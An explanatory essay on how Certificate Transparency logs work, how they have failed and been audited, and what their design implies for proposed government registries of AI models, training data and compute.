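# What Certificate Transparency Teaches About Registries for AI Models, Training Data and Compute

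## What problem did certificate logs solve, and what would an AI registry record?

Certificate Transparency is a system of public lists that show which organisations have vouched for the identity of which websites. Engineers at Google designed it after a break-in at a Dutch company in 2011 let attackers impersonate Google to users in Iran. Chrome, Safari and Firefox now reject a website's credentials unless they include evidence that they were submitted to the lists. The lists have taken in more than 17 billion entries since 2013, according to Cloudflare, which runs some of them. Some policy researchers want governments to set up AI registries where developers would record the models they release, the data they trained them on and the computing power they used. In both cases, the public relies on specialised organisations' statements, which few outsiders can check.

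### Certificates and the organisations that issue them

When someone types a bank's address into a browser, the browser has to confirm that the computer that answers belongs to the bank. This relies on a pair of keys, two long numbers that the bank generates together. The bank keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. It uses the private key to compute a *digital signature* on a message, a short value that anyone can check against the public key. The check fails if a single character of the message has changed or if someone signed with a different key. A signature therefore shows who signed a message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the message is true.

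An impostor can generate a pair of keys too, so the browser also needs a *certificate*, a small file stating that a particular public key belongs to a particular domain name, such as example.com. The certificate carries the signature of a *certificate authority* (CA), an organisation that browser makers trust to make such statements. Most CAs are companies, but some are governments or non-profits. Before signing, the CA checks that the applicant controls the domain, for instance by asking the applicant to add a random value to the domain's public address records. The browser holds a list of trusted CAs and accepts a certificate if its signature leads back to one of them.

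The weakness is that any CA on the list can certify any domain. Ben Laurie's *Certificate Transparency* put the number of CAs at several hundred, and Cloudflare compares the arrangement to a castle with 150 doors. Choosing a careful CA doesn't protect a bank, because browsers will also accept a certificate for its domain from the most careless CA on the list. Someone who obtains such a certificate and can redirect the bank's visitors can read their passwords while the browser shows a secure connection. Engineers call it *misissuance* when a CA issues a certificate without the domain owner's permission or against the rules.

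### The break-in at DigiNotar

*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report for the Dutch government, reconstructs the worst known case. An intruder broke into the web servers of the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar on 17 June 2011, reached the part of the network that held the certificate servers on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew of and believed it had contained the damage. But it had missed one that covered every address under google.com, which attackers used for weeks to intercept traffic meant for Google. The usual figure of 300,000 victims is rough, because the investigators counted internet addresses rather than people. They found 298,140 addresses from which browsers had checked the certificate's validity with DigiNotar's server, 95% of them in Iran.

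Google learned of the attack by luck. Its Chrome browser had a built-in list of the keys it would accept for Google's own sites, a technique called pinning, so it showed an error where other browsers showed nothing. One user posted about the error on a help forum. Emily Stark, who worked on Chrome's implementation of Certificate Transparency, wondered in *Certificate Transparency: a bird's-eye view* whether anyone would ever have discovered the attack without that post.

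DigiNotar's own records could not show how far the damage went. Investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not say whether there were more, because the log files were on the same eight servers that the intruder had taken over. The intruder had deleted or changed records there, so the lack of suspicious entries in a log file proved nothing. The software may also have been able to produce false certificates with the serial numbers of genuine ones. Browser makers had no safe way to tell genuine certificates from false ones, so they had to reject everything that DigiNotar had signed, including certificates for Dutch government services. Laurie recalls that for a time the Dutch could not buy or sell cars or clear customs electronically. DigiNotar went bankrupt on 20 September 2011.

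### Detecting false certificates instead of preventing them

Adam Langley, another of the Google engineers, wrote in ImperialViolet's *Certificate Transparency* (2012), his notes for a talk to internet engineers, "Certificates are public statements that everyone trusts, but they aren't public record." He knew of the real certificates for google.com but had no way to know whether others existed.

Preventing misissuance would be better than discovering it, and engineers had tried, but Laurie finds problems with each alternative. If every site pinned its keys as Google did, a site that lost its key would be unreachable until the pin expired. If browsers asked independent observers whether they had seen a certificate before, every routine renewal would look suspicious. Eric Rescorla gives a more general reason why prevention is difficult in Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency,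 Part I*. Deciding who owns a name sometimes takes human judgement, for example when an owner has lost the keys and wants the name back. Outsiders cannot directly verify such a decision, and anyone with the discretion to make it can abuse it. Certificate Transparency's designers left that discretion with the CAs and tried to make sure that no CA could use it in secret.

The project's website, *Certificate Transparency*, describes roughly the following process among five parties. A *domain owner* applies to a *certificate authority (CA)* for a certificate. The CA makes its checks and sends a preliminary version of the certificate to several *transparency logs*, public lists that accept new entries but in which nobody can change or remove an entry without detection. Each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate, usually within 24 hours, and the CA builds these promises into the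 final certificate. When someone visits the site, their *browser* looks for the promises and refuses the connection if there are too few. *Monitors*, which companies, researchers or private individuals may run, read the new entries and alert domain owners to certificates for their names. An owner who finds a certificate it never requested can ask the CA to revoke it, and browser makers can stop trusting a CA that misbehaves.

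The scheme works against deliberate fraud because browsers refuse unlogged certificates. Otherwise, a dishonest CA, or an intruder in an honest one, would leave the false certificate out of the logs. Had the system existed in 2011, the attackers would have had to log their google.com certificate, which Google could have seen within about a day, or use one that browsers with the new check would reject. Detection still depends largely on the domain owner. Google may know every certificate it has requested, but a small business often does not, and Rescorla expects that false certificates for small sites could easily go unnoticed.

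### The difference between a log and a registry

The logs themselves do very little. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), the technical standard that first defined them, requires a log to check that a submitted certificate leads back to a known CA, mainly to keep out spam. Nobody checks at that point whether the domain's owner wanted the certificate. The standard also doesn't specify what an owner should do after finding a false one, and says only that businesses already have ways of dealing with such problems. Other parties handle these matters, chiefly the browser makers, who decide which CAs and logs to accept.

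A log in this sense is a data structure with an operator. A *registry* is an institution that keeps a list and decides who may enter what, under which rules, who checks the entries, and who resolves disputes. Many registries, such as those for companies or medical devices, don't use a tamper-evident log, and a log can exist without anyone enforcing rules about its contents. A government that wants an AI registry therefore has to decide separately how to set up the institution and how to keep the list.

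Three kinds of record matter most for an AI registry, and the first depends on a cryptographic *hash*, a short string of fixed length that a computer calculates from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, any change gives a different one, and nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish a hash to commit itself to one exact file without showing it.

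The developer in these examples, Tarnfield, and its model Tarn-4 are invented.

| Kind of record | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model release | "Tarnfield released Tarn-4 on 3 March 2026. The model consists of 48 files with the following hashes. Licence: research use only." |
| Training-data declaration | "Tarnfield trained Tarn-4 on 18 trillion tokens of text and code. The data included no books from the Marlowe Press catalogue." |
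| Compute report | "Training Tarn-4 took 3 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations between October 2025 and January 2026." |

A token is a word or a fragment of one, and a floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic. If Tarnfield signs these entries and a log includes them, Tarnfield cannot later deny having made them or quietly replace the data declaration once a lawsuit begins. Anyone who has downloaded Tarn-4 can recompute the hashes and see whether the files match the release entry. Readers can't check the other two entries this way, so they learn only what Tarnfield said about its training data and compute, and when.

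Hicks (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of transparency systems built on logs, treats this as a general limit: securing a log does not make its entries true. One of his examples is a company that logs its own salaries to show that it pays men and women equally. If employees cannot verify that the calculation included them, the logging can work perfectly while the figures are wrong. Such a system lacks *ground truth*, the knowledge needed to say whether an entry is correct. On the web, the CA writes the entry, and the domain owner knows whether it is right and has a strong reason to check. In the AI registry, Tarnfield writes about itself, and Marlowe Press, which has a reason to doubt the declaration, has never seen the training data.

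### The 2024 proposal for national model registries

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed plan for an AI registry. It proposes that each national government keep a central database of the most capable models and require developers to register a model before the public can use it. The registry is meant to show officials what the leading models can do and what risks they carry, help them identify the models to which a rule applies, let legislators write narrower rules, and build expertise in the civil service. The plan includes no licences or mandatory safety standards.

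A model would have to be registered if it crossed any one of several thresholds, set just above the models of the time. The example values are 10²⁶ floating-point operations in training, 10¹⁴ tokens of training data, or 10¹² active parameters (the adjustable numbers used when a model runs). A lower limit of 10²³ operations applies to models for dangerous fields such as biological weapons. Tarn-4 would have to register because of its training compute alone. The entry would name the developer and give the model's size, training compute, amount and type of data, and an outline of its design. It would also describe security measures, the results of any tests the developer had run, and how the developer monitors the model after release. Developers would review their entries twice a year.

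The plan's summary lists provenance among the things to record about training data, but the detailed recommendation asks only for the number of tokens and for categories such as text, images or genetic data. It leaves out the material's source and copyright status for now because of expected resistance from AI companies, so Tarnfield would not have to report anything about Marlowe Press.

McKernon and colleagues say little about who would verify any of this. A reported token count should be within 5% of the correct value, and reported compute "within 10% of an independent assessment". Tarnfield's figure would pass if that assessment came out between about 2.7 and 3.3 × 10²⁶ operations, but they don't say who would make it. They mention that inspectors in the United States confirm what laboratories register about dangerous pathogens, but their own design has no inspectors, and they mention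 audits only as something a registry might eventually make possible. They rely mainly on fines for developers and a requirement that business customers use only registered models.

That last duty resembles the browser's refusal, and the paper compares the proof of registration that developers would display with the padlock that browsers show for websites. But the public could only look up whether a model is registered. Only approved officials could read the entries, since these may contain trade secrets or information useful to attackers. The 2013 standard, by contrast, forbids log operators from putting any conditions on retrieving their data. Under the confidential plan, no outside monitor could compare Tarnfield's entry with its own information, so all the checking would fall to a government that, according to the paper, still has to build its expertise.

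Publishing the entries in a log would remove that obstacle, but some people who know the web's system well doubt that it transfers. tialaramex (2021), in *Transparency*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN about a project to log software signatures, complains that people keep copying Certificate Transparency for problems that resemble the original only on the surface. The comment argues that the cryptography serves to keep honest CAs honest, and that a plain published file would bring nearly the same benefit if nobody were tempted to tamper with it. This is one reader's opinion, and DigiNotar partly answers it, because the tampering there came from an intruder, whom a plain file on the CA's own servers would not have stopped. The complaint about bad copies is harder to dismiss. Hicks also doubts that the conditions that helped the web's logs succeed will often recur. Google designed the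 system, makes the dominant browser and runs some of the logs, so it had both a reason to keep the system going and the power to make CAs take part. In most other fields, he argues, the designers may lack one or the other.

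## How does a log prove that nothing has been removed or changed?

With a plain published file, which the commenter tialaramex thought would do nearly as well as a transparency log, a reader can tell whether the operator has altered an old line only by keeping a full copy and comparing it with the current file. With billions of certificates, hardly anyone would do that. A certificate log arranges its entries so that the reader has to keep only one short hash. The operator can then prove, with about a kilobyte of data, that every entry the hash covers is still in the log and in the same order.

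### From eight entries to one hash

In this invented example, a registry's log holds eight model releases. Each entry includes the hashes of the model's files and the developer's signature.

| Entry | Release | Logged in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ostrel Mini, 12 files | 26 February |
| 2 | Fennimore's Finch-2, 9 files | 2 March |
| 3 | Tarnfield's Tarn-4, 48 files | 3 March |
| 4 | Hesterby's Kestrel-7, 30 files | 5 March |
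| 5 | Ostrel Large, 64 files | 9 March |
| 6 | Pallister's Moth, 4 files | 11 March |
| 7 | Fennimore's Finch-2.1, 9 files | 16 March |
| 8 | Hesterby's Kestrel-8, 36 files | 20 March |

The log's software hashes each entry, which gives H1 to H8. It then joins neighbouring hashes end to end in pairs and hashes each pair, so H1 and H2 give H1–2, H3 and H4 give H3–4, and so on. It does the same with those four results and then with the remaining two, which leaves a single hash at the top. This structure is a *Merkle tree*.

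```
                    H1–8
             /                \
         H1–4                  H5–8
        /    \                /    \
    H1–2      H3–4        H5–6      H7–8
    /  \      /  \        /  \      /  \
   H1  H2    H3  H4      H5  H6    H7  H8
```

If anyone changes one character of entry 3, H3 changes, and with it H3–4, H1–4 and H1–8. The top hash therefore fixes the content and order of all eight entries. *RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, is a later version of the 2013 standard and gives the exact rules. Under one rule, a different byte goes in front of an entry than in front of a pair of hashes before hashing. Otherwise, someone could pass off the 64 bytes that make up H1 and H2 as an entry. Under another, if the length of the list is not a power of two, the left branch holds as many entries as the largest power of two below that length. When the log had five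 entries, its top hash was therefore the hash of H1–4 and H5.

At regular intervals the operator signs a *checkpoint* (called a "signed tree head" in the web standards), which contains the time, the number of entries and the top hash.

### Proving that an entry is in the list

Someone who has downloaded Tarn-4 wants to know whether entry 3 is really in the log. They have the entry and the checkpoint for eight entries. The log sends three hashes, H4, H1–2 and H5–8, and the check runs as follows:

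1. Hash entry 3 to get H3.
2. Hash H3 with H4 to get H3–4.
3. Hash H1–2 with H3–4 to get H1–4.
4. Hash H1–4 with H5–8 and compare the result with the top hash in the checkpoint.

If the two match, entry 3 is in the tree, because in practice nobody can find three hashes that combine with a missing entry to produce a top hash the operator has already signed. The three hashes are an *inclusion proof*, and the person checking it doesn't need the other seven entries.

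Each doubling of the list adds one level to the tree and so one hash to the proof. For *n* entries the proof has about log₂(*n*) hashes of 32 bytes each. That is 21 hashes (672 bytes) for a log of two million entries and 31 hashes (992 bytes) for a log of two billion.

### Proving that the list has only grown

Marlowe Press, the publisher that suspects Tarnfield of training on its books, saved the log's checkpoint on 9 March, when the log had five entries. On 20 March it fetches the new checkpoint and asks for a *consistency proof* between the two. The log sends four hashes: H5, H6, H7–8 and H1–4.

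Marlowe Press first hashes H1–4 with H5, which must give the top hash it saved on 9 March. It then hashes H5 with H6, hashes the result with H7–8, and hashes H1–4 with that second result, which must give the new top hash. Both calculations use the same H1–4 and H5, so if both succeed, the five old entries are unchanged at the start of the new list. For a log of *n* entries, the proof needs at most log₂(*n*) rounded up, plus one, hashes, or 1,024 bytes for two billion entries.

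Suppose Tarnfield finds a fault in one of Tarn-4's files after 9 March and replaces the file. The log's operator agrees to slip the new file's hash into entry 3, so that it looks as if the public had the corrected model from the start. The operator recalculates H3, H3–4, H1–4 and the top hash and signs a new checkpoint. An inclusion proof for the altered entry will succeed against that checkpoint, because the new tree's hashes all match, but the consistency proof will fail. If the operator sends the new H1–4, Marlowe Press's first calculation no longer gives the hash from 9 March. If the operator sends the original H1–4, the first calculation works but the second fails, and no other value can satisfy both.

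Marlowe Press then holds two checkpoints, both signed by the operator, that cannot belong to the same growing list. It caught the change only because it had kept the earlier checkpoint. Only someone with a copy of the old entries can find out which one changed. An operator might also keep showing Marlowe Press the old list while showing everyone else the altered one, and the proofs alone do not solve this problem.

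### Why web certificates carry promises instead

In practice, browsers receive something weaker than an inclusion proof with each certificate, although they could check a proof on the spot. Rescorla explains why in the second part of Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency*. A proof can't exist until the log has added the entry and its operator has signed a checkpoint covering it. If that happened once a day, websites would wait twelve hours for a certificate on average. CAs normally issue within seconds, and for a busy site whose certificate has just expired, a day's wait is an emergency. CAs also had little to gain from logging, and Google needed nearly all of them to take part before Chrome could reject unlogged certificates without breaking large parts of the web.

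A log of the original design answers a submission immediately with only a signed promise to add the certificate, called a *signed certificate timestamp* (SCT). The log must add the certificate within the *maximum merge delay*, which Chrome caps at 24 hours for these logs. Without this deadline the promise would mean little, because an operator who had left a certificate out could always claim that it would be added soon.

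Rescorla thinks that letting browsers accept a log's promise to publish a certificate, without proof that it has done so, gave up most of what the tree was for. A dishonest CA that colludes with two logs (three for certificates that last longer than 180 days) can show visitors a certificate that neither log ever publishes. The colluders can also date each promise a few minutes before the visit, so that the deadline for publishing never seems to have passed. Browsers could ask for the proof later, but asking about one certificate would tell the log's operator which site the user had visited. Chrome does check a small sample of promises against Google's own copy of the logs, which may expose a broken promise, but only after the visitor has accepted the certificate. Rescorla concludes that a simpler scheme, in which logs countersign certificates and publish them, would protect users about as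 well, and that the trees are expensive preparation for a time when browsers check proofs.

Much of this criticism does not apply when the person relying on an entry checks the proof itself. The case for using a Merkle tree in an AI registry therefore depends on whether developers can wait for that proof.

### Waiting a second for the proof

Newer logs have made the wait for a submission to enter the tree very short. *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API* (Valsorda, 2024) introduced a new kind of log, which Valsorda developed with Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA. It holds each submission, adds everything that has arrived to the tree once a second, and only then answers. A submission takes about 0.7 seconds on average and 1.5 seconds at most. The specification that grew out of this work is called *Static CT* because the log publishes its tree as ordinary files of 256 hashes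 or entries each. Monitors download the files and assemble proofs themselves, whereas an older log has to look up an answer to every request in a database of several terabytes.

CAs still get an SCT back, so they could keep their submission systems, but the SCT now states the entry's position in the list. When copying SCTs into certificates, Cybertrust Japan left this new field empty and NAVER encoded it incorrectly, according to agwa.name's *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025). Either mistake invalidates the SCT's signature, so browsers ignore the SCT.

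Chrome requires Static CT logs to include entries within a minute. DeBlasio (2025), writing for Chrome's team in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, explained that the limit isn't zero because a log could assign a position before publishing the entry, and even a published entry may take a moment to reach every reader. By December 2025, almost half of the logs for certificates expiring in early 2027 used the Static CT design, and Let's Encrypt had scheduled its older logs to shut down in February 2026 (Aas, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*).

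*Merkle Tree Certificates*, a July 2026 draft standard by Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, proposes replacing the promise altogether by reversing the order of events. The CA first writes the certificate's contents into its own log. Other parties then check the log and sign its state, and the CA builds the certificate from those signatures and an inclusion proof.

An AI registry could require inclusion proofs from the start, counting a model as registered only when its developer holds one. A developer that has spent months on a model can wait two seconds for the proof before releasing it. On 3 March, Tarnfield would submit its entry and get back the entry's position, a checkpoint for three entries and a proof consisting of the single hash H1–2. It would publish all this alongside Tarn-4's 48 files. Anyone who downloaded the model could then check the entry offline, without telling the log's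 operator which model they were using. Tarnfield would never hold a valid receipt for an entry that was missing from the log.

Valsorda's design gives up some availability for speed. Each log runs on a single server, and when Valsorda announced the design, Ben Laurie warned that such logs would be out of service more often. He also worried that many logs relying on the same cloud company's storage might go down together. On the web, a CA that can't reach one log turns to another. A registry with only one log would have to halt releases until the server was back. Developers could put up with that for a few hours but hardly for a week, so even a small registry would want a second log with a different operator.

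### How logs fail by accident

On 30 June 2021, a monitor called Cert Spotter recalculated the top hash of a log named Yeti 2022 from its first 65,569,149 entries, and the result did not match the log's signed checkpoint. Andrew Ayer, who runs the monitor, traced the mismatch to entry 65,562,066, whose hash was not in the tree. He worked out the correct hash and flipped its bits one at a time until he found a version that was in the tree. One of the 256 bits was wrong, probably because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray, according to agwa.name's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021).

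The operator could not repair the log. To keep the published checkpoint, it would have had to find a certificate that matched the faulty hash, which nobody can do. To correct the tree, it would have had to sign a second checkpoint for the same number of entries, which outsiders could not have distinguished from tampering. The log became read-only, and browsers prepared to stop relying on it.

Operators have broken the 24-hour deadline more often. In November 2023, the data centre that housed Cloudflare's logs lost all power, and thousands of certificates missed their deadline. In spring 2025, Chrome retired three logs run by the CA DigiCert within two days. *Retiring DigiCert Nessie2025 in Chrome* (DeBlasio, 2025) explains that one had dropped submissions because its database was overloaded. *Retiring DigiCert Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1 in Chrome* (DeBlasio, 2025) reports that the other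 two had been unreliable for more than a week and were still missing a significant number of promised certificates. Chrome had found the gaps in all three by sampling promises. A full disk stopped Mammoth2024h1, a log run by the CA Sectigo, and *Mammoth2024h1 CT log has stopped accepting new entries* (Stradling, 2024) lists the remedies as a replacement log and eight times the disk space. Static CT logs avoid missed deadlines by including each certificate before they answer, but a flipped bit can still ruin such a log.

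Seven logs had failed before Yeti 2022, and none of these failures affected people browsing the web. One reason is that every certificate carries promises from several logs. Browsers require at least one promise from a log they still accept, but the others can come from logs they accepted when the promises were made. The other reason is that operators divide their logs by time, so that each log takes only certificates that expire within a certain period, usually six months. A failure therefore spoils only one operator's record of one period, and the CAs move on to other logs.

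Dividing logs creates extra work, because every new period needs new logs that browsers have approved in time. In late 2025 Google's logs for early 2027 entered Chrome's list 40 days late, after someone set a 70-day timer instead of a 30-day one, and two of DigiCert's were missing from Apple's list. Other logs were ready, but 16 CAs used the unapproved ones and issued certificates that some browsers rejected. An AI registry could open one log a year with far less risk of this, since it would have few submitters and could give them a single list of logs to use. If it also required each release to be in two logs run by different operators, a flipped bit in one would not affect the other's proofs.

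### Keeping entries checkable for decades

Certificates last 398 days at most, and operators shut down logs soon after their entries expire. DigiCert announced in May 2026 that it would switch off its old 2024 and 2025 logs on 4 June (Roos, 2026). Valsorda replied asking for copies of the most recent ones for a public archive, which already had the others. Model releases don't expire. A court might want to know in 2045 which files Tarnfield released in March 2026, so a registry would need to plan for archives from the beginning rather than leave them largely to volunteers, as the web does.

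The signatures may not last that long either. A log uses a hash function to protect the entries under a checkpoint and a signature scheme to show that the checkpoint came from the operator. If someone finds a way to forge signatures, they can produce a false checkpoint dated March 2026 that looks as genuine as the real one. Laurie and colleagues let each log choose its hash function and signature scheme from a list that engineers can extend, but the log can't change them later. To switch, an operator closes the log and opens another. Client software then stores the old log's last checkpoint as a fixed setting, so the operator can destroy the old private key.

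A registry could go further and enter the old log's final checkpoint in the new log, under the new signature scheme. The checkpoint's top hash covers every old entry, so one new signature would protect them all. It would also preserve the developers' own signatures as evidence. Suppose the scheme that Tarnfield used for entry 3 fails in 2035, and Tarnfield then says that someone forged the entry. The log would show that the signature already existed in 2026, when nobody could forge one. This works only if the operator makes the transfer before the old scheme fails. A broken hash function would be worse, because the registry would have to build a new tree from the complete entries and developers would have to hash the original model files again. Somebody would need to have kept both the entries and the files.

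In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so a software update to the same scheme would not remove them. The companies say the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public, but they did not name the algorithms or disclose the methods. A registry's operator therefore can't tell from the statement whether the log's signature scheme is affected.

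The newer US *post-quantum* standards, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, are not affected. They use different mathematics, which their designers chose to resist attacks by future quantum computers. The two companies have brought forward their own switch to these standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies had backed the US government's call for a faster transition.

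A new registry has little reason to begin with the older signature schemes. The usual objection to post-quantum schemes is the size of their signatures. Benjamin and colleagues compare 64-byte signatures with post-quantum replacements of 2,420 bytes, a burden for a browser that receives several with every certificate. A person downloading gigabytes of model files would not notice one such signature on a checkpoint. But newer schemes can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July 2026 researchers using an AI model significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that no production system yet used. An operator could guard against this by signing each checkpoint under two schemes with unrelated mathematics, which would add a few kilobytes.

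## How can anyone know that the log shows everyone the same list?

Suppose Tarnfield has two versions of Tarn-4. Government testers examined one that refuses dangerous requests, but Tarnfield sells its customers another that refuses far fewer. The registry's operator helps hide the difference by keeping two lists of eight entries that differ only in entry 3. That entry holds the hashes of the tested files in the regulator's list and the hashes of the sold files in the customers' list. Engineers call showing different lists to different parties a *split view*.

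Inclusion proofs do not reveal that the operator keeps two lists. On 20 March the operator signs a checkpoint for each list. The customers' version of entry 3 leads to the top hash in the customers' checkpoint, and the regulator's version leads to the top hash in the regulator's checkpoint. Consistency proofs do not reveal the second list either, because the operator adds every later release to both lists and each list only grows.

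The customer and the regulator can expose the deception by comparing checkpoints. If both checkpoints cover eight entries, the operator has signed two different top hashes for a list of the same length. An honest operator never does this, and anyone can verify both signatures. If the customer's checkpoint covers eight entries and the regulator's covers nine, they can ask the operator for a consistency proof, but the operator can pretend that the server is down. If the regulator has kept all nine entries, though, it can quickly hash the first eight itself and show that the result contradicts the customer's checkpoint.

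### Gossip through websites

Engineers call this comparison of checkpoints *gossip*. A regulator and a company could do it by email, but browsers don't know one another, and many run behind home routers, where outsiders can't contact them directly. Designers therefore looked for a go-between.

*Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues, 2015) proposes that browsers exchange checkpoints with the websites they visit. A browser attaches the latest checkpoint it has to its encrypted requests, and the website replies with its own latest. Each side asks the log for a consistency proof between the two and keeps only the larger. Neither needs the smaller one, because any list that contradicts it also contradicts every larger list that extends it. To avoid detection, an attacker who shows a victim a false list must therefore keep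 the victim's browser away from every honest participating website.

The simulation covered a year of traffic in 112 countries, with one browser in a thousand taking part. About 70% of these browsers held a checkpoint from the past day, compared with fewer than 22% without gossip. The share was still 64% when google.com was the only participating website. In the version that produced these figures, browsers passed on consistency proofs along with checkpoints, and the extra queries to the log came to 0.006% of connections. The simulation measured only how well checkpoints spread, but it is reasonable to infer that this would expose an attack quickly.

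*Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018) is a broader proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. It would also let browsers exchange checkpoints through websites. When a browser revisited a website, it would send back the certificates and promises it had received from that site before. This reveals little about the user, since the site can already recognise its visitors. If an impostor had supplied a false certificate on the earlier visit, the real site would eventually receive it. Users could also choose an auditor they trusted with their browsing history and send it everything their browsers had collected.

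A log operator can track visitors by signing a separate checkpoint for each one and recognising it when it turns up again. Nordberg and his co-authors therefore wanted browsers to pass on only recent checkpoints, and none from logs that sign new ones too often, so that many people would always hold the same one.

*Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (Dahlberg, Pulls and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way to compare checkpoints without relying on browsers to do it. Routers copy any checkpoint that passes through them unencrypted, and separate computers later ask the log to prove that the copies are consistent. The log's operator can't tell which router a request comes from, so it doesn't know which list to show. Using routes measured in about 3,500 networks, the paper estimates that a few well-connected networks could protect many users. But browsers would have to start fetching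 checkpoints without encryption, while most internet traffic is moving toward encryption. The design also can't protect a user if the attacker controls their whole connection.

No browser adopted gossip. Nordberg said in *Gossiping in CT*, his slides for the task force's meeting in Singapore, that he knew of no browser implementation, and the proposal he wrote with colleagues has since expired. *CTng*, a 2026 security conference paper by Kong, James and colleagues, reports that nobody has standardised or deployed a gossip protocol for certificate logs.

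Privacy was one obstacle. Browsers avoid asking logs for proofs because the requests reveal information about users, so they have no checkpoints to compare. Another obstacle was that websites would have had to install new software to catch dishonest log operators, which few of them would have considered their problem. Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues (2022) note in *SoK: SCT Auditing in Certificate Transparency* that a browser with evidence of fraud also needs help from someone such as its maker, who can remove the log from the accepted list.

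### How Chrome looks for broken promises

On the web, a dishonest operator can hide a certificate without keeping a second list, by breaking its promise (the SCT) to publish it. Chrome's *SCT auditing* looks for such omissions.

Stark and Thompson (2020), in *Opt-in SCT Auditing*, designed the first version for users who had agreed to share security data with Google. Their browsers upload a random sample of the certificates they meet, and Google checks whether the logs contain them. DeBlasio (2021), in *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing*, announced a plan to include everyone who had not turned off Safe Browsing, Chrome's protection against dangerous sites. Users no longer opt in to the basic check, but they can opt out. In October 2023 DeBlasio described the resulting arrangement in a discussion that Wang (2022) had opened with *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?*

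| Safe Browsing setting | What Chrome sends to Google |
|---|---|
| Off | Nothing |
| Standard (the default) | For a small sample of connections, a query that matches a group of promises. If Google should know the promise but doesn't, Chrome also sends the certificate, its promises and the site's name. |
| Enhanced | For a small sample of connections, the certificate, its promises and the site's name |

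In its standard setting, Chrome sends Google only part of a promise's hash. Google returns all the promises it knows that match that part, and Chrome looks for its own among them. Google learns that the user visited one of several sites, but not which one.

Lehmkuhl (2024), in *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*, got details of the auditing from Chrome's engineers. Chrome samples one certificate in 10,000. By default, it skips 1,024 promises from popular sites and sends at most three full reports over the browser's lifetime. Chris Thompson of Chrome expected most users to make few or no audits.

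Lehmkuhl, a doctoral student in cryptography, found that the groups hide less than Chrome's engineers had calculated. More than 95% of page loads go to the million most popular domains, so a typical group contains only about two sites that the user is likely to have visited. DeBlasio agreed that the team had overlooked this, but considered it a small loss of privacy because audits are rare.

DeBlasio also wrote that the scheme "isn't an effective tool against a targeted attack" but works for noticing logs that fail by accident. It had recently detected that one log, Sabre 2025h1, had missed its deadline for adding certificates. Stark and Thompson had already described how an attacker could avoid detection by using the false certificate on only a few people, by watching the network to find out whose browsers send reports and not attacking those people, or by blocking the reports while the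 victim is on a network that the attacker controls.

A more private method is *private information retrieval*, which lets a client fetch a record without the server learning which one. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe a version in which the server takes about a second to answer a query on a log of 268 million certificates, and the exchange uses 6 kilobytes of data. But two operators who don't collude must keep identical copies of the log. A dishonest operator could also sign a different checkpoint for every proof it sends, then identify the user when the browser asks whether that checkpoint is consistent with an earlier one.

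None of this fully shows that everyone sees the same list, because Chrome's audits compare promises with the logs as Google sees them. An operator who showed Google the full list but gave a bank's monitor a shortened one would pass every audit, and the bank would miss the false certificate.

### Whom the evidence can convict

Treitz and Künnemann (2026) examined these schemes in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* using Tamarin, a program that either finds an attack on a model of a protocol or proves that none exists. In their model, the attacker controls the network and can corrupt CAs, log operators and monitors, but can't break the cryptography. They asked whether, after a browser accepts a false certificate, honest parties have enough evidence to name everyone responsible and nobody innocent. The answer varied by scheme, even with an honest monitor that knows which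 certificates the domain's owner requested.

| System | Can the monitor identify the CA behind a false certificate? | Can it identify a lying log operator? |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency alone | Only if the log operators are honest | No |
| With SCT auditing | Yes, even if the log operators are dishonest | Yes |
| With gossip | Only if the log operators are honest | Yes |

Certificate Transparency alone fails when log operators collude with a corrupt CA to hide an entry, because monitors then find nothing suspicious. The attacker can choose its accomplices from the seven or eight log operators that browsers accept.

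Auditing gives the monitor a certificate signed by the CA, so a false one is evidence against the CA whatever the log's operator does. If the certificate's promise has no matching entry in the log, the certificate is also evidence against the operator. Gossip gives the monitor only a checkpoint, which contains a hash and the operator's signature. The monitor can then tell that the operator has shown two lists, but not which certificate is missing or whether that certificate was false. A dishonest operator can cause this alarm over a genuine certificate.

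The same would be true of Tarn-4. If the customer sends the regulator only its checkpoint, the regulator learns that the operator lied, but not which of the eight entries it lied about or whether the developer took part. If the customer also sends its version of entry 3 and the inclusion proof, the regulator can see Tarnfield's signature on hashes that differ from those in the regulator's own list. The regulator then has evidence against both Tarnfield and the operator.

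The result for auditing holds only for certificates that someone actually audits. If attackers use false certificates on *n* users and each user's browser audits with probability *p*, Treitz and Künnemann give the chance that at least one audit takes place as

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each of *n* browsers independently runs the audit with probability *p*, the chance of at least one audit is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With Chrome's sampling rate of one in 10,000, an attack on 50 people has a 0.5% chance of being audited. An attack on 298,140 addresses, the number in the DigiNotar case, would lead to about 30 audits on average, so detection would be almost certain unless the attackers blocked the reports.

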